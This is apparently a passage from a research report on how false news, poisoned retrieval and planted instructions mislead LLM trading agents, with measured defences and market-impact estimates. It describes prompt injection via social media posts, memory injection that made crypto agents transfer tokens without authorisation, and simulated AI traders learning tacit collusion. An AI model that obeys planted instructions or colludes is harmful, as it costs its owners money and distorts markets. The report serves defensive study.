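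The sample is also too small to rank the five kinds of false item. Each percentage in the upper rows comes from one item and eight stocks, so a rate of 12% could mean the item worked every time on one stock and never on the others. But the gap between the aggregator and the debate is much too large for one stock to explain.

None of the teams removed the false story. In every run, at least one agent before the trader repeated parts of it. The aggregator design worked because the trader received a cautious summary and decided not to act on it.

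Wang and Saxena think the debate failed because two rounds of discussion created an apparent consensus, which the trader took as confirmation. But the trader in the debate also read the full discussion, while the traders in the other designs received an assessment that another agent had filtered. This difference could also explain the failure, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

### How a falsehood spreads in a debate

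Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to one, two or all three copies of a model, then had the three debate general questions about facts, common sense and morality. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote among three copies that had read the same material but never talked to each other.

When only one copy had read the falsehood, the debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The misled copy disagreed with the others more often, which gave it more chances to change their answers, but it wasn't unusually persuasive. The others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

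Discussion helped more when most of the team had read the falsehood, raising accuracy by up to 24 points compared with voting without discussion. But when all three copies had read the false passage, the team was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single copy that hadn't read it. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy. Becker and colleagues used the passages most likely to mislead a model, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

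### When a vote protects

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of AI trading agents on Bitcoin and four large American stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. In the full system, analysts gathered evidence, researchers argued for and against buying, a trader proposed a decision, and a risk manager made the final decision.

Na and colleagues replaced 10% of the articles that the news analyst received with invented ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the final decision moved to the attacker's target, and left out days when the system had already chosen that target. When the target was "sell", 21.8% of decisions moved to it, and when it was "buy", 19.1% did. Replacing 80% of the articles raised the "buy" rate only to 30.6%. Some of these changes may be random, and the researchers don't report how often decisions moved to the target in repeated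 runs without an attack.

They then compared designs using smaller teams of three analysts. One analyst read prices, one read social media and one read the news, so the false articles reached only the news analyst directly. They tested a chain, an aggregator, a vote, and a design in which the analysts read one another's reports and revised their own before an aggregator combined them. The table shows the success rates with 10% of the news replaced.

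| Design | GPT-4.1, target "sell" | GPT-4.1, target "buy" | Qwen3-235B, target "sell" | Qwen3-235B, target "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Revision, then aggregator | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Aggregator | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |

With GPT-4.1, the vote was the best design against false bad news and the worst against false good news. The other two analysts' opinions explain the difference. Let c be the chance that the misled analyst votes for the attacker's target, and q the chance that one of the other two already favours it. If these are independent,

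chance that the attack succeeds = c × q.

At least one unaffected analyst already voted to buy on 44.6% of the occasions when the attacker could have changed the decision to "buy". The attack succeeded on 44.2% of those occasions, so the news analyst must have supplied the missing vote almost every time another analyst voted to buy. The unaffected analysts presumably almost never voted to sell, so false bad news usually left a decision to sell one vote short.

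A vote protects a team only if most of its analysts are unaffected and those analysts don't already favour the decision the attacker wants. When the attack reached two of the three analysts, through both news and social media, the success rate of attacks aimed at a "buy" decision rose to 68.7%.

With Qwen, by contrast, letting the analysts revise their reports made false bad news more effective than with a plain aggregator, perhaps because the revisions spread the false claim. Qwen's "buy" figures are less reliable because it already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 decisions to change in each design. Small gaps elsewhere in the table also mean little, because success rates differed by about four points on average when Na and colleagues repeated their GPT-4.1 tests.

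The teams still resisted attacks better than a single agent with the same model and information. Three kinds of attack meant to produce a "buy" decision succeeded on average 70% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and 29% to 48% of the time against the teams. With Qwen, they succeeded 88% of the time against the single agent and 60% to 82% of the time against the teams.

### Changed decisions and lost money

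A team that changes fewer decisions doesn't necessarily lose less money. Suppose an account holds $10,000 of Corvane shares, and a false report makes the agents sell them twice.

| | Price change before the agents buy back | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Falls 5% | Avoids a $500 loss |
| Second sale | Rises 8% | Misses an $800 gain |

The attack succeeded both times, for a success rate of 100% and a net cost of $300. If the account had held no shares the second time, the sell order would have had no effect. The success rate would still be 100%, but the account would be $500 better off than without the attack.

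Na and colleagues measured the financial effect of attacks by changing one day's decision at a time in a simulated $100,000 account. False news changed 20.5% of decisions, and the account gained an average of $4 per attempt. Instructions planted in social media posts changed 26.9% of decisions and cost the account an average of $30 per attempt. For both attacks, the median successful change had no effect on the account's final value. Even an attack that overrode the risk manager's prompt and changed 97% of decisions cost only $43 per attempt.

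Repeated attacks, in which false news appeared throughout the three months and always favoured buying, did more damage. The next table shows how far each GPT-4.1 team outperformed an investor who bought and held the same assets.

| Design | Decisions changed to "buy" | Lead without attack | Lead with false news | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, then aggregator | 14.2% | 6.3 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
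| Aggregator | 23.6% | 5.4 points | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Chain | 41.6% | 4.6 points | −0.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Vote | 44.2% | 12.3 points | 0.3 points | 12.0 points |

In this comparison, teams lost more when the attack changed more of their decisions. But the voting team lost more than twice as much as the chain, although the attack changed nearly the same share of their decisions. One likely reason is that the voting team chose "buy" on only 11 of 305 occasions without an attack, so it probably avoided falling assets until the false good news led it to buy them. When the attack used planted instructions instead of false news, it changed more of the aggregator's decisions than the revision design's, yet the aggregator lost only 1.5 points, compared with 6.5 for the revision design.

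The simulation ignored trading costs and covered a single quarter, so these losses might not recur in another market. To know what an attack could cost, an owner needs to measure both changed decisions and returns.

### Separate evidence matters more than extra agents

Wang and Saxena found that an aggregator protects a team, while Na and colleagues concluded that no architecture is inherently robust. These findings are compatible. Wang and Saxena averaged results from one model, mostly for stocks their agents had no plan to trade. Na and colleagues varied the model and the attacker's target, and the aggregator's success rate ranged from 5.6% to 66.7%. An aggregator can reduce the effect of a false report when its other evidence supports a different conclusion, but it is much less able to do so when that evidence is missing or already favours the attacker's target.

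A team can resist false news even without separate news feeds. The analysts in Wang and Saxena's aggregator design all read the same news, but the team also had real prices and indicators, which a false post couldn't alter. The debate design had the same market data and still failed, so unaltered evidence helps only if the design gives it enough weight.

Adding agents can't replace that evidence. A classical result known as Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. For three voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

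3p² − 2p³,

or 78% if p is 70%. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that this certainty disappears when the voters share their evidence. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If a news feed is misleading one day in ten, even a thousand competent agents that rely on it will be right only about 90% of the time.

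Using models from different companies may not make the agents independent either. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, most of them in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously chose "buy" more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the formula for related reports in the previous section, three such models are worth

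3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03

independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model on its own, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

Zhang counted only "buy" and "sell" decisions, so the comparison leaves out days when one model chose to wait and makes the models look more alike than they are. The data also included no planted false news. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a weaker version of the same problem in panels of models that judge answers. A panel was equivalent to only about two or three independent votes however many models the researchers added, and models beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

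Giving each analyst a different source is more promising than giving more analysts the same source. In the Apple experiment by Sua and colleagues, teams whose analysts had different sources lost less than a single agent. But different sources can repeat the same falsehood. If a news site reports the rumour about Corvane's customer after seeing it on X, the news analyst and the social media analyst will both be misled, and they form a majority in a vote of three. An analyst that reads only Corvane's filings would not see the rumour, but it also couldn't confirm a genuine loss until the company reported it.

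## Could one false report make many agents trade at once and move a market?

False reports have moved whole markets for a few minutes at a time, and trading software probably made those moves faster. If enough AI agents acted on the same false report, they could plausibly move a small company's share price, but moving a large company's would take far more agents.

### Three false reports that moved prices

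At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.9%, according to The Week. KQED, a public broadcaster, cited a Reuters estimate that the fall erased $136.5 billion of market value. Quartz's *Someone could have just made a ton of money* reported that share prices began to recover after about three minutes and had fully recovered after seven.

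On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and the S&P 500 briefly fell about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) said this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

On 7 April 2025, a post on X wrongly said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on most of his tariffs. The S&P 500 rose nearly 6% in ten minutes, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. The claim apparently came from one person misreading an economic adviser's comment, as reported in Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), so perhaps nobody meant to deceive anyone.

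| False report | Move in the S&P 500 | Duration | Change in market value | Evidence of automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Down 0.9% | Recovered in about 7 minutes | $136 billion | Commentators cited the speed of the fall and software that reacts to keywords |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Down 0.3% | About 10 minutes | Roughly $100 billion | An analyst said that trading machines had picked up the story |
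| Tariff headline, 2025 | Up nearly 6% | 10-minute rise, within a swing of about 30 minutes | $2.4 trillion | Commentators cited algorithms that scan headlines |

The evidence of automated trading is mostly inference. In Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, a critic of high-speed trading argued that people wouldn't have reacted as fast as the market did in 2013. The analyst quoted in Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* thought the 2023 dip was small for such alarming news. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* said that funds using trading algorithms "likely" fuelled the 2025 rise, and that a shortage of willing sellers magnified it. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange also reacted, cheering the news.

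The dollar figures measure the change in value of every share in the index, not the amount traded. A few sales at a lower price also reduce the market value of the shares nobody sold. DW, the German broadcaster, put the 2023 loss at $500 billion, but a 0.3% fall would equal that only if the index were worth about $167 trillion. The 2025 figures imply that it was worth about $40 trillion, so the 2023 loss was probably nearer $100 billion.

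The tariff headline also shows how one mistake can appear to have several sources. The post came from an account with just over 1,100 followers, according to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM. An account with more than 850,000 followers soon repeated it, CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). An agent that looked for confirmation then could have found both a television network and a news agency repeating the same error.

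### Deployed agents

None of these events is a documented case of an AI agent trading on a forged document, a misleading chart or a coordinated campaign. LLM-based trading agents didn't exist in 2013, and commentators on the later events mention only machines and algorithms in general. The experiments in earlier sections used simulations or historical data, and Wang and Saxena say they targeted no deployed agent. When AFM described the risk in April 2026, its example of a false report moving a market was the tariff headline from a year earlier.

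The small number of reported cases is only weak evidence that deployed agents are safe. To report a case, an agent's owner would have to notice a bad trade, find the item that prompted it and learn that the item was false. An owner might never investigate a trade that made money.

Tricking an agent into sending its funds away is a separate problem. AFM describes academic experiments in which researchers planted malicious instructions in the stored memory of agents that trade cryptocurrency. The agents could then transfer tokens without authorisation, and the instructions continued to affect them later. AFM calls this memory injection and distinguishes it from prompt injection because the altered memory persists. The experiments show that someone can steal from an agent by planting instructions, but not that the agent would buy Corvane shares because of a false report about the company. A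 theft also doesn't change the market price unless the thief sells what they took.

### Why agents might trade together

Disagreement normally limits the effect of a report. Suppose 10,000 agents each trade $16,000 of shares in Corvane, the invented pump maker, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. Most of the orders cancel out. For N independent agents that each trade an amount Q, the typical difference between total buying and total selling is

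√N × Q = √10,000 × $16,000 = $1.6 million.

If a false report makes all of them buy, the difference is N × Q, or $160 million. Their combined effect is a hundred times larger, even though the number of agents and the size of their orders haven't changed.

Wang and Saxena argue that agents are likely to trade in the same direction because they read the same public feeds, run on a small number of models and learned similar ideas of what makes a report credible. AFM, writing about trading software in general, warns that when many systems use similar news and social media feeds, manipulated sentiment can trigger one-sided trading by those that don't assess their sources. AFM also cites an analysis of 680 million citations in AI answers, in which over 6% of the search tool Perplexity's citations came from Reddit. A false post there could reach agents whose owners never chose Reddit as a source.

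There is some evidence that different models respond alike. In Wang and Saxena's tests, selected false events changed decisions in all four models, which came from three companies, and Zhang found that three companies' models made highly correlated errors on stocks. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLM traders' strategies varied less than people's in a simulated market. But those traders kept the price close to the asset's underlying value and produced only small bubbles, behaviour that would tend to stabilise a market. A false report could undermine that stability by changing the agents' estimates of the asset's value.

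The first orders could lead to others. Wang and Saxena describe how a burst of buying could raise the price quickly enough to attract traders who follow trends. A burst of selling could trigger stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Their agent follows trends and sets a stop-loss price with every order, so agents that bought at similar prices might also sell at similar prices. These would be genuine orders from unconnected customers, so a regulator could find the manipulation harder to recognise than if one trader had placed fake orders.

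They didn't measure any of this. They simulated one account at a time, using historical prices that its orders couldn't change. The argument also depends on timing, because an agent that makes one decision each morning would have missed all three events above. A false report published overnight could reach many such agents before the market opened, but the company would also have more time to deny it.

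### What 10,000 agents could do

The $160 million total starts from Wang and Saxena's finding that false good news led their agent to place orders worth about $16,000. A more general estimate is

total orders = agents × share that read the report × share that trade on it × order size.

The table compares the $160 million case with a more cautious one. It uses illustrative daily trading volumes of $10 billion for a large company's shares and $10 million for Corvane's.

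| | Every agent trades | More cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Read the report | 100% | 30% |
| Trade on it in the same direction | 100% | 50% |
| Order size | $16,000 | $5,000 |
| Total orders | $160 million | $7.5 million |
| Share of a day's trading, large company | 1.6% | 0.075% |
| Share of a day's trading, Corvane | 1,600% | 75% |

Orders worth $160 million are small compared with a full day's trading in the large company's shares, but not compared with a few minutes of it. The American stock market is open for six and a half hours a day, so a stock that trades $10 billion a day trades about $26 million in an average minute. If all the orders arrived within one minute, they would be about six times the normal volume. The same orders for Corvane would equal 16 days of trading, and most of them probably couldn't go through at anything close to the current price.

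The $160 million figure assumes that every agent reads the report, believes it and has money available. It also assumes that each account is as large as the one in the experiment, where half the buying power was borrowed. Interactive Brokers' autonomous mode doesn't allow borrowing, which would roughly halve the order. The calculation also doesn't subtract orders from people or software selling to the agents.

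Another assumption is that 10,000 agents follow the same company. Robinhood reported over 150,000 customers with accounts for agents in September 2026, so 10,000 would be about 7% of them. That is possible for Apple or Nvidia but seems unlikely for a small pump maker like Corvane. Far fewer agents could affect Corvane, though. At $5,000 each, 200 agents could supply a tenth of a day's trading in its shares, compared with 200,000 for the large company. An attacker therefore has to choose between shares that many agents follow and shares that a few agents could move. Agents that search the whole market for news would make that choice easier, because they might find a story about Corvane without already following it.

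To turn orders into a price change, Wang and Saxena use a measure called Kyle's lambda (λ):

price change = λ × net buying.

For a thinly traded stock, they use a λ of about 10⁻⁷ and estimate that a single agent's order costs its owner $5 to $20 by moving the price. This estimate makes sense if λ is the proportional price change per dollar of orders. A $16,000 order would then raise the price by 0.16%, and the agent would pay about half of that increase on average, or $12.80.

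They then estimate the total cost as about $10 per agent, but note that the cost rises faster when orders arrive together. By the same formula, 100 agents buying together would raise the price by 16%, and each would overpay by about $1,280 instead of $12.80. For 10,000 agents, the formula gives a rise of 1,600%, so it doesn't work for orders this large. Even the 16% may be too high, because price changes usually grow more slowly than order size.

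### What would limit the move

Agents with different strategies and holdings wouldn't all react the same way. Wang and Saxena found that an agent's response depended on whether it already planned to buy and how cautious its settings were. An agent that buys a fund on a schedule would not react to the report. But selling by other agents would only partly counter the effect, because few small accounts hold Corvane shares to sell.

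Traders who recognise the error have a reason to trade against it. If a false report raises Corvane's price by 16%, they can sell at the higher price and buy back after the denial. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, give some evidence that such competition makes prices more accurate. The Sharpe ratio of a strategy that traded on an LLM's reading of genuine headlines fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024, while more people adopted LLMs. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices had begun to reflect news sooner, leaving less profit for the strategy.

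That finding only partly applies to false news. Traders who react faster to genuine headlines may also react faster to false ones, before anyone has checked them. Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that prices adjusted more slowly for small companies, where trading against a pricing error is costlier and riskier. The correction of such errors is therefore likely to be weakest in small companies' shares, which are also the ones agents could move most easily.

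Some informed traders might even make the error larger. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated AI speculators learned to earn the kind of profits that colluding traders make, without any agreement or communication. In later work by the same team, summarised by Goldstein (2026), speculators that plan ahead learned to buy together, which created a bubble, and then sell together, which caused a crash-like fall. The model includes investors who buy because prices have risen, according to the abstract in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Trend-following agents misled by a false report would fit that description. However, these simulated speculators learned by trial and error instead of reading news, and the results don't show that real traders would behave this way.

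Trading halts can give people time to check a report. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in Avon after the false takeover offer in 2015, but the price had already risen. Only a fall of at least 7% triggers a market-wide halt in the United States, so none of the three events in the first table would have caused one.

A quick denial also helps, although it doesn't reverse trades that agents have already made. In 2025, a CNBC correspondent corrected the tariff story on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact. Avon took about an hour and a half to respond to the false report about it. The White House can reach the whole market at once, but a small company may need hours to learn of a false report and respond.

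### How much trading agents do

The effect on a market also depends on what share of its trades agents make, and reliable figures are scarce. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* cites an estimate that accounts using AI make over 60% of US stock trades. The article doesn't define "using AI", and trading firms used automated software long before LLMs, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much trading is done by agents that read news.

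Regulators have described autonomous trading on a much smaller scale. AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and usually still needed human approval. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Both statements concerned professional firms more than retail customers, and both came before Robinhood and Interactive Brokers announced their newest products in the autumn.

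Lopez-Lira's slides for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* describe LLM-based strategies in use with 50 million under management, presumably in dollars. If so, the $160 million in the estimate is more than three times that whole portfolio. A portfolio with a few owners could still affect one small stock on one day, especially if it concentrated its money there.

### What regulators have said

Regulators see correlated trading as a risk that could grow but has not yet caused a crisis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying a shock. A year later, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that would threaten the whole financial system, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it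 is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

Using different models may not remove the risk. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from outside the Bank said that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make firms' systems fail together even if their models differed. They were discussing operational failures, but the same reasoning applies to agents that run on different models and read the same false headline.

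The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that correlations between AI users in markets were particularly hard to monitor. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that this was partly because of limited data and a lack of transparency. The population estimate above is therefore hard to test, since even a regulator may not know how many agents follow one stock or which models they use.

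AFM suggests that European market abuse rules may need a broader interpretation to cover people who manipulate the data that trading models read, instead of placing misleading orders themselves. It also recommends testing how models react to one another, because a model that behaves sensibly alone may still add to a wave of buying or selling.

In May 2026, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published guidance for supervising regulated firms' use of AI, including agents, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). An agent that a customer builds and connects to a broker may therefore receive less scrutiny than a bank's own system. If thousands of customers connected similar agents, supervisors would need to look at their combined orders, because each account alone would be too small to attract attention.

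In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are studying this kind of group behaviour by observing LLM agents that act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Breeden said the experiments should help show which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The researchers could give some of the agents a false report, let their orders change the price, and measure how many agents it takes to move the market and how quickly other traders correct the error.

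## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Several defences reduce the effect of false reports, but most of those researchers have measured also discard genuine news or change the agent's decisions when nobody is attacking. An agent's owner can instead limit how much it trades on one unconfirmed item. This works even if nobody realises the item is false, but the agent earns less from true news.

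### What a filter can learn from the text

Suppose someone posts on Monday that federal investigators arrested the chief executive of Corvane, the invented pump maker, that morning. The post is false, but an identical post on Friday is true. A filter that reads only the text has to treat both the same way, because the text doesn't show whether the arrest happened. Wang and Saxena describe such a filter as a function D(x), which equals 1 if it flags the text x and 0 if it doesn't. Where false and genuine reports share the same form, such a filter can catch more of the false ones only by flagging more of the genuine ones too.

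The argument applies only to filters that judge one item at a time by its text alone, before anyone has checked the claim, and not to defences that use other evidence, such as the company's accounts, a second news outlet or proof of who issued the item. It also assumes that false reports resemble genuine ones, which Wang and Saxena infer from their test of source names and urgent language. They didn't measure how well any text filter performs.

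If AI-written articles had a recognisable style, a text filter might work after all. Lu and Zhang tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i before seeing it. The false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A filter set to remove 5% of genuine articles removed every false one, or 92% of them when a different model measured the perplexity. But it caught only 31% of a second set of false articles with less predictable wording. The articles that got through flipped 67% of forecasts, not far below the 74% without a filter.

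Zhang and Stadie found even less difference in style. A detector of machine-written text placed 226 of their 230 false articles about prediction-market questions within the range of genuine news. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those articles, whereas Lu and Zhang used a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters. The detector relied on language models from 2019, so a newer detector might do better. However, it could also flag genuine announcements that a company drafted with an LLM.

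### Why most alarms would be wrong

As with forged receipts, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when false items are rare. Let b be the share of items that are false, c the share of false items that the filter catches, and w its false-positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are correct = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w).

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is false, and a filter catches 90% of false items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are false, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine items, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

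Zhang and Stadie asked models to identify fabricated passages in a test where one in five passages was false. These models had much higher false-positive rates. The last two columns apply the formula to each model's results.

| Model | False passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 5 is false | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 54% | 0.5% |
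| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 37% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 32% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 27% | 0.1% |

A benchmark with many false items can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a real news feed. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark cited by Liu and colleagues, covers "reference-free" detection, in which a model judges a financial text without a trusted source to compare it with. The argument about text-only filters applies to this kind of detection. To judge a detector from its score on such a test, a buyer would need to know how often it flags genuine breaking news as false, as well as the share of falsehoods it catches.

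Liu and colleagues also note, citing the benchmark, that financial misinformation often comes from small edits to a trend, a figure or a cause. Such edits are harder to detect than invented stories. Zhang and Stadie tested a filter that removed 99.7% of invented articles, but only 35% of genuine articles with one altered fact.

An owner can make a filter more useful by applying it only to items that would trigger a large trade. If 1 in 20 of those items were false, 49% of the example filter's alarms would be correct. There would also be far fewer alarms, so a person could check each one.

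### Allow-lists and separate forecasts

An allow-list accepts only articles from approved publishers, which avoids having to judge the text. Lu and Zhang tried a list of the 2,000 most frequent of the about 10,600 publishers in their archive. They also tested a forecaster that makes a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and reports the median. A single false article can influence only one of these forecasts.

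The table shows how often false articles flipped the standard forecaster's prediction to "yes". About 12% of forecasts flip by chance. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Defence | False articles | Forecasts flipped | Brier score on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 56% | 0.250 |
| None | 5 | 74% | 0.250 |
| Allow-list | 5, from unlisted publishers | 14% | 0.248 |
| Allow-list | 5, labelled with listed publishers' names | 77% | 0.248 |
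| Separate forecasts | 1 | 18% | 0.222 |
| Separate forecasts | 5 | 52% | 0.222 |

The allow-list worked only when the publisher labels were accurate. Lu and Zhang therefore recommend identifying publishers by signed feeds or verified web addresses instead of by the names in an article's data. Verification wouldn't stop every false report because, as Zhang and Stadie point out, an allow-list would admit paid press-release services, which an attacker can also use. The list had no measurable effect on the Brier score, but a trader who follows small companies could lose the trade magazines and local papers that report on them first.

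Making a separate forecast from each article improved accuracy on clean data. The small model tended to predict "yes" when it read many articles together, and separate forecasts reduced that bias. A stronger model might not benefit in the same way, and any model that reads each article alone can't combine facts from two of them. The protection weakens as the false articles approach a majority, because the median forecast then moves toward the forecasts based on them.

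### Filtering passages and dividing the archive

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences on newer models. In passage filtering, the forecasting model first checks each retrieved passage separately and discards any it classifies as fabricated. In partitioned retrieval, the system divides its archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each and reports the median.

Suppose seven forecasts of the change in Corvane's share price are −1.2%, −1.0%, −0.8%, −0.7%, −0.6%, −0.5% and −0.3%, and a false article in the eighth part produces a forecast of +4%. The median of all eight is −0.65% and the mean is −0.14%. The false article removes most of the predicted fall from the mean but hardly changes the median.

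The next table shows the results for stock questions with one false article. The last column shows how many decisions changed when the researchers reran the undefended system, which indicates how much of the change was random.

| Defence | Forecasts reversed without it | Forecasts reversed with it | Clean decisions changed | Changed by a second run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
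| Partitioned retrieval | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

The result for partitioned retrieval comes from the defence's most favourable case, in which a false article reaches one forecast instead of all eight. When the systems ran their own searches on a separate set of questions, the reduction was only from 22% to 14%.

Passage filtering discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the fresh news articles in a control test. A model can't use its training data to check events that happened after training ended, so it may reject a surprising true story along with a false one. Of the forecasts that were large enough to act on without filtering, only 37% were still large enough and in the same direction with filtering.

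Partitioned retrieval has a similar drawback. If only one genuine article reports an important event, that article also reaches only one forecast. The defence reduced the system's response to fresh genuine news by about a third. It also protected less well when several false articles covered the same invented event. With four such articles, 38% of forecasts reversed.

Combining the two defences lowered that rate to 11%, close to the 9% that reversed by chance. The combination was less effective when the attack used many subtly altered articles, with a reversal rate of 18%. That figure comes from only 42 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 29%, so the defence may have failed badly or hardly at all.

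The drawbacks of the combination are clearer. It changed 29% of decisions on clean data. Rerunning the undefended system changed 9%, so the defences probably account for about 20 percentage points. The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 model calls, so one forecast for each of 100 stocks would take 4,800.

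Zhang and Stadie found that neither defence alone measurably reduced accuracy. But the undefended forecaster was right only about half the time on these questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. The changed decisions may have been no worse than the originals. Even so, an owner who trusts the agent's strategy would want to know why a defence changes its decisions so often.

Many of the systems that most need these two defences can't use both. A private archive can be divided into eight parts but the open web can't, so a forecaster that searches the web can use only passage filtering. Filtering did nothing against the subtly altered articles, which reversed 32% of opposing forecasts both with and without it.

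### Comparing news with past prices

Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin trading agent a summary of recent prices alongside the news. It covered returns, volatility, falls from recent peaks and unusual movements over periods such as the past 30 trading days. It also described similar past periods and how the price moved afterwards. The agent could then give less weight to a story that didn't match the market's movements.

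| | Without price history | With price history |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 69% | 42% |
| Days on which the decision changed | 16 of 60 (27%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| Return with false news | 22.27% | 32.26% |

A five-day difference in one two-month period could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also don't report how the agent with price history behaved without false news. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the extra data made the agent resist false stories or trade differently in general, and either could explain the higher return.

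Past prices are most useful for checking claims about the past. If a post describes a three-week collapse in Corvane's shares, an agent with the prices can see that the shares rose. But yesterday's price can't show whether investigators arrested the chief executive this morning. The first agents to read that news would see a normal price history whether or not the arrest was real. If the report was false, agents that read it later might see a fall caused by earlier readers, which would seem to confirm it.

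### What proof of origin can establish

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who issued a document and whether it has changed since. A digital signature can provide it. Corvane would sign a press release with a private key, a secret number that only Corvane should hold. Anyone could then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If a forger changed one digit of a revenue figure, the check would fail.

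Wang and Saxena suggest that agents act only on claims that their issuer has signed or that carry an EDGAR filing number. They give two reasons why this wouldn't be enough. First, a signature proves only who issued a claim, so the sham company behind the false Fitbit offer could have signed that offer with a valid key. Second, genuine early news is often unsigned, because a company may take hours to confirm a leak and has little reason to sign a report that exposes its own fraud. An agent that waited for signatures would react late to much true news. Wang and Saxena didn't test the idea, and they say that the infrastructure it needs doesn't exist yet.

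An agent can already search EDGAR for a filing instead of following a link in a post. It should check who submitted the filing as well as which company it is about, since the false Avon offer appeared under Avon's name. For a takeover, the agent could then look for a response from the target company. The lack of a filing proves little on the first day, because American companies generally have four business days to report a major event.

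Machine-readable accounts allow a more precise check. Listed American companies label the figures in their annual and quarterly reports so that software can identify revenue, debt and other items. Suppose someone posts that Corvane's revenue fell to $78 million last quarter. An agent could retrieve the labelled figure, see that revenue was $104 million and reject the claim. It could also retrieve figures for the quarters that a selective chart leaves out. But the accounts may be months old, so they can't confirm that Corvane lost a customer yesterday.

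Content credentials are signed records of the camera or program that made an image and of any later edits. They could show that a supposed news photograph came from an image generator. A missing record is weak evidence of forgery, because many genuine images never had one and others lose theirs when someone takes a screenshot. A chart with valid credentials can still show invented sales figures.

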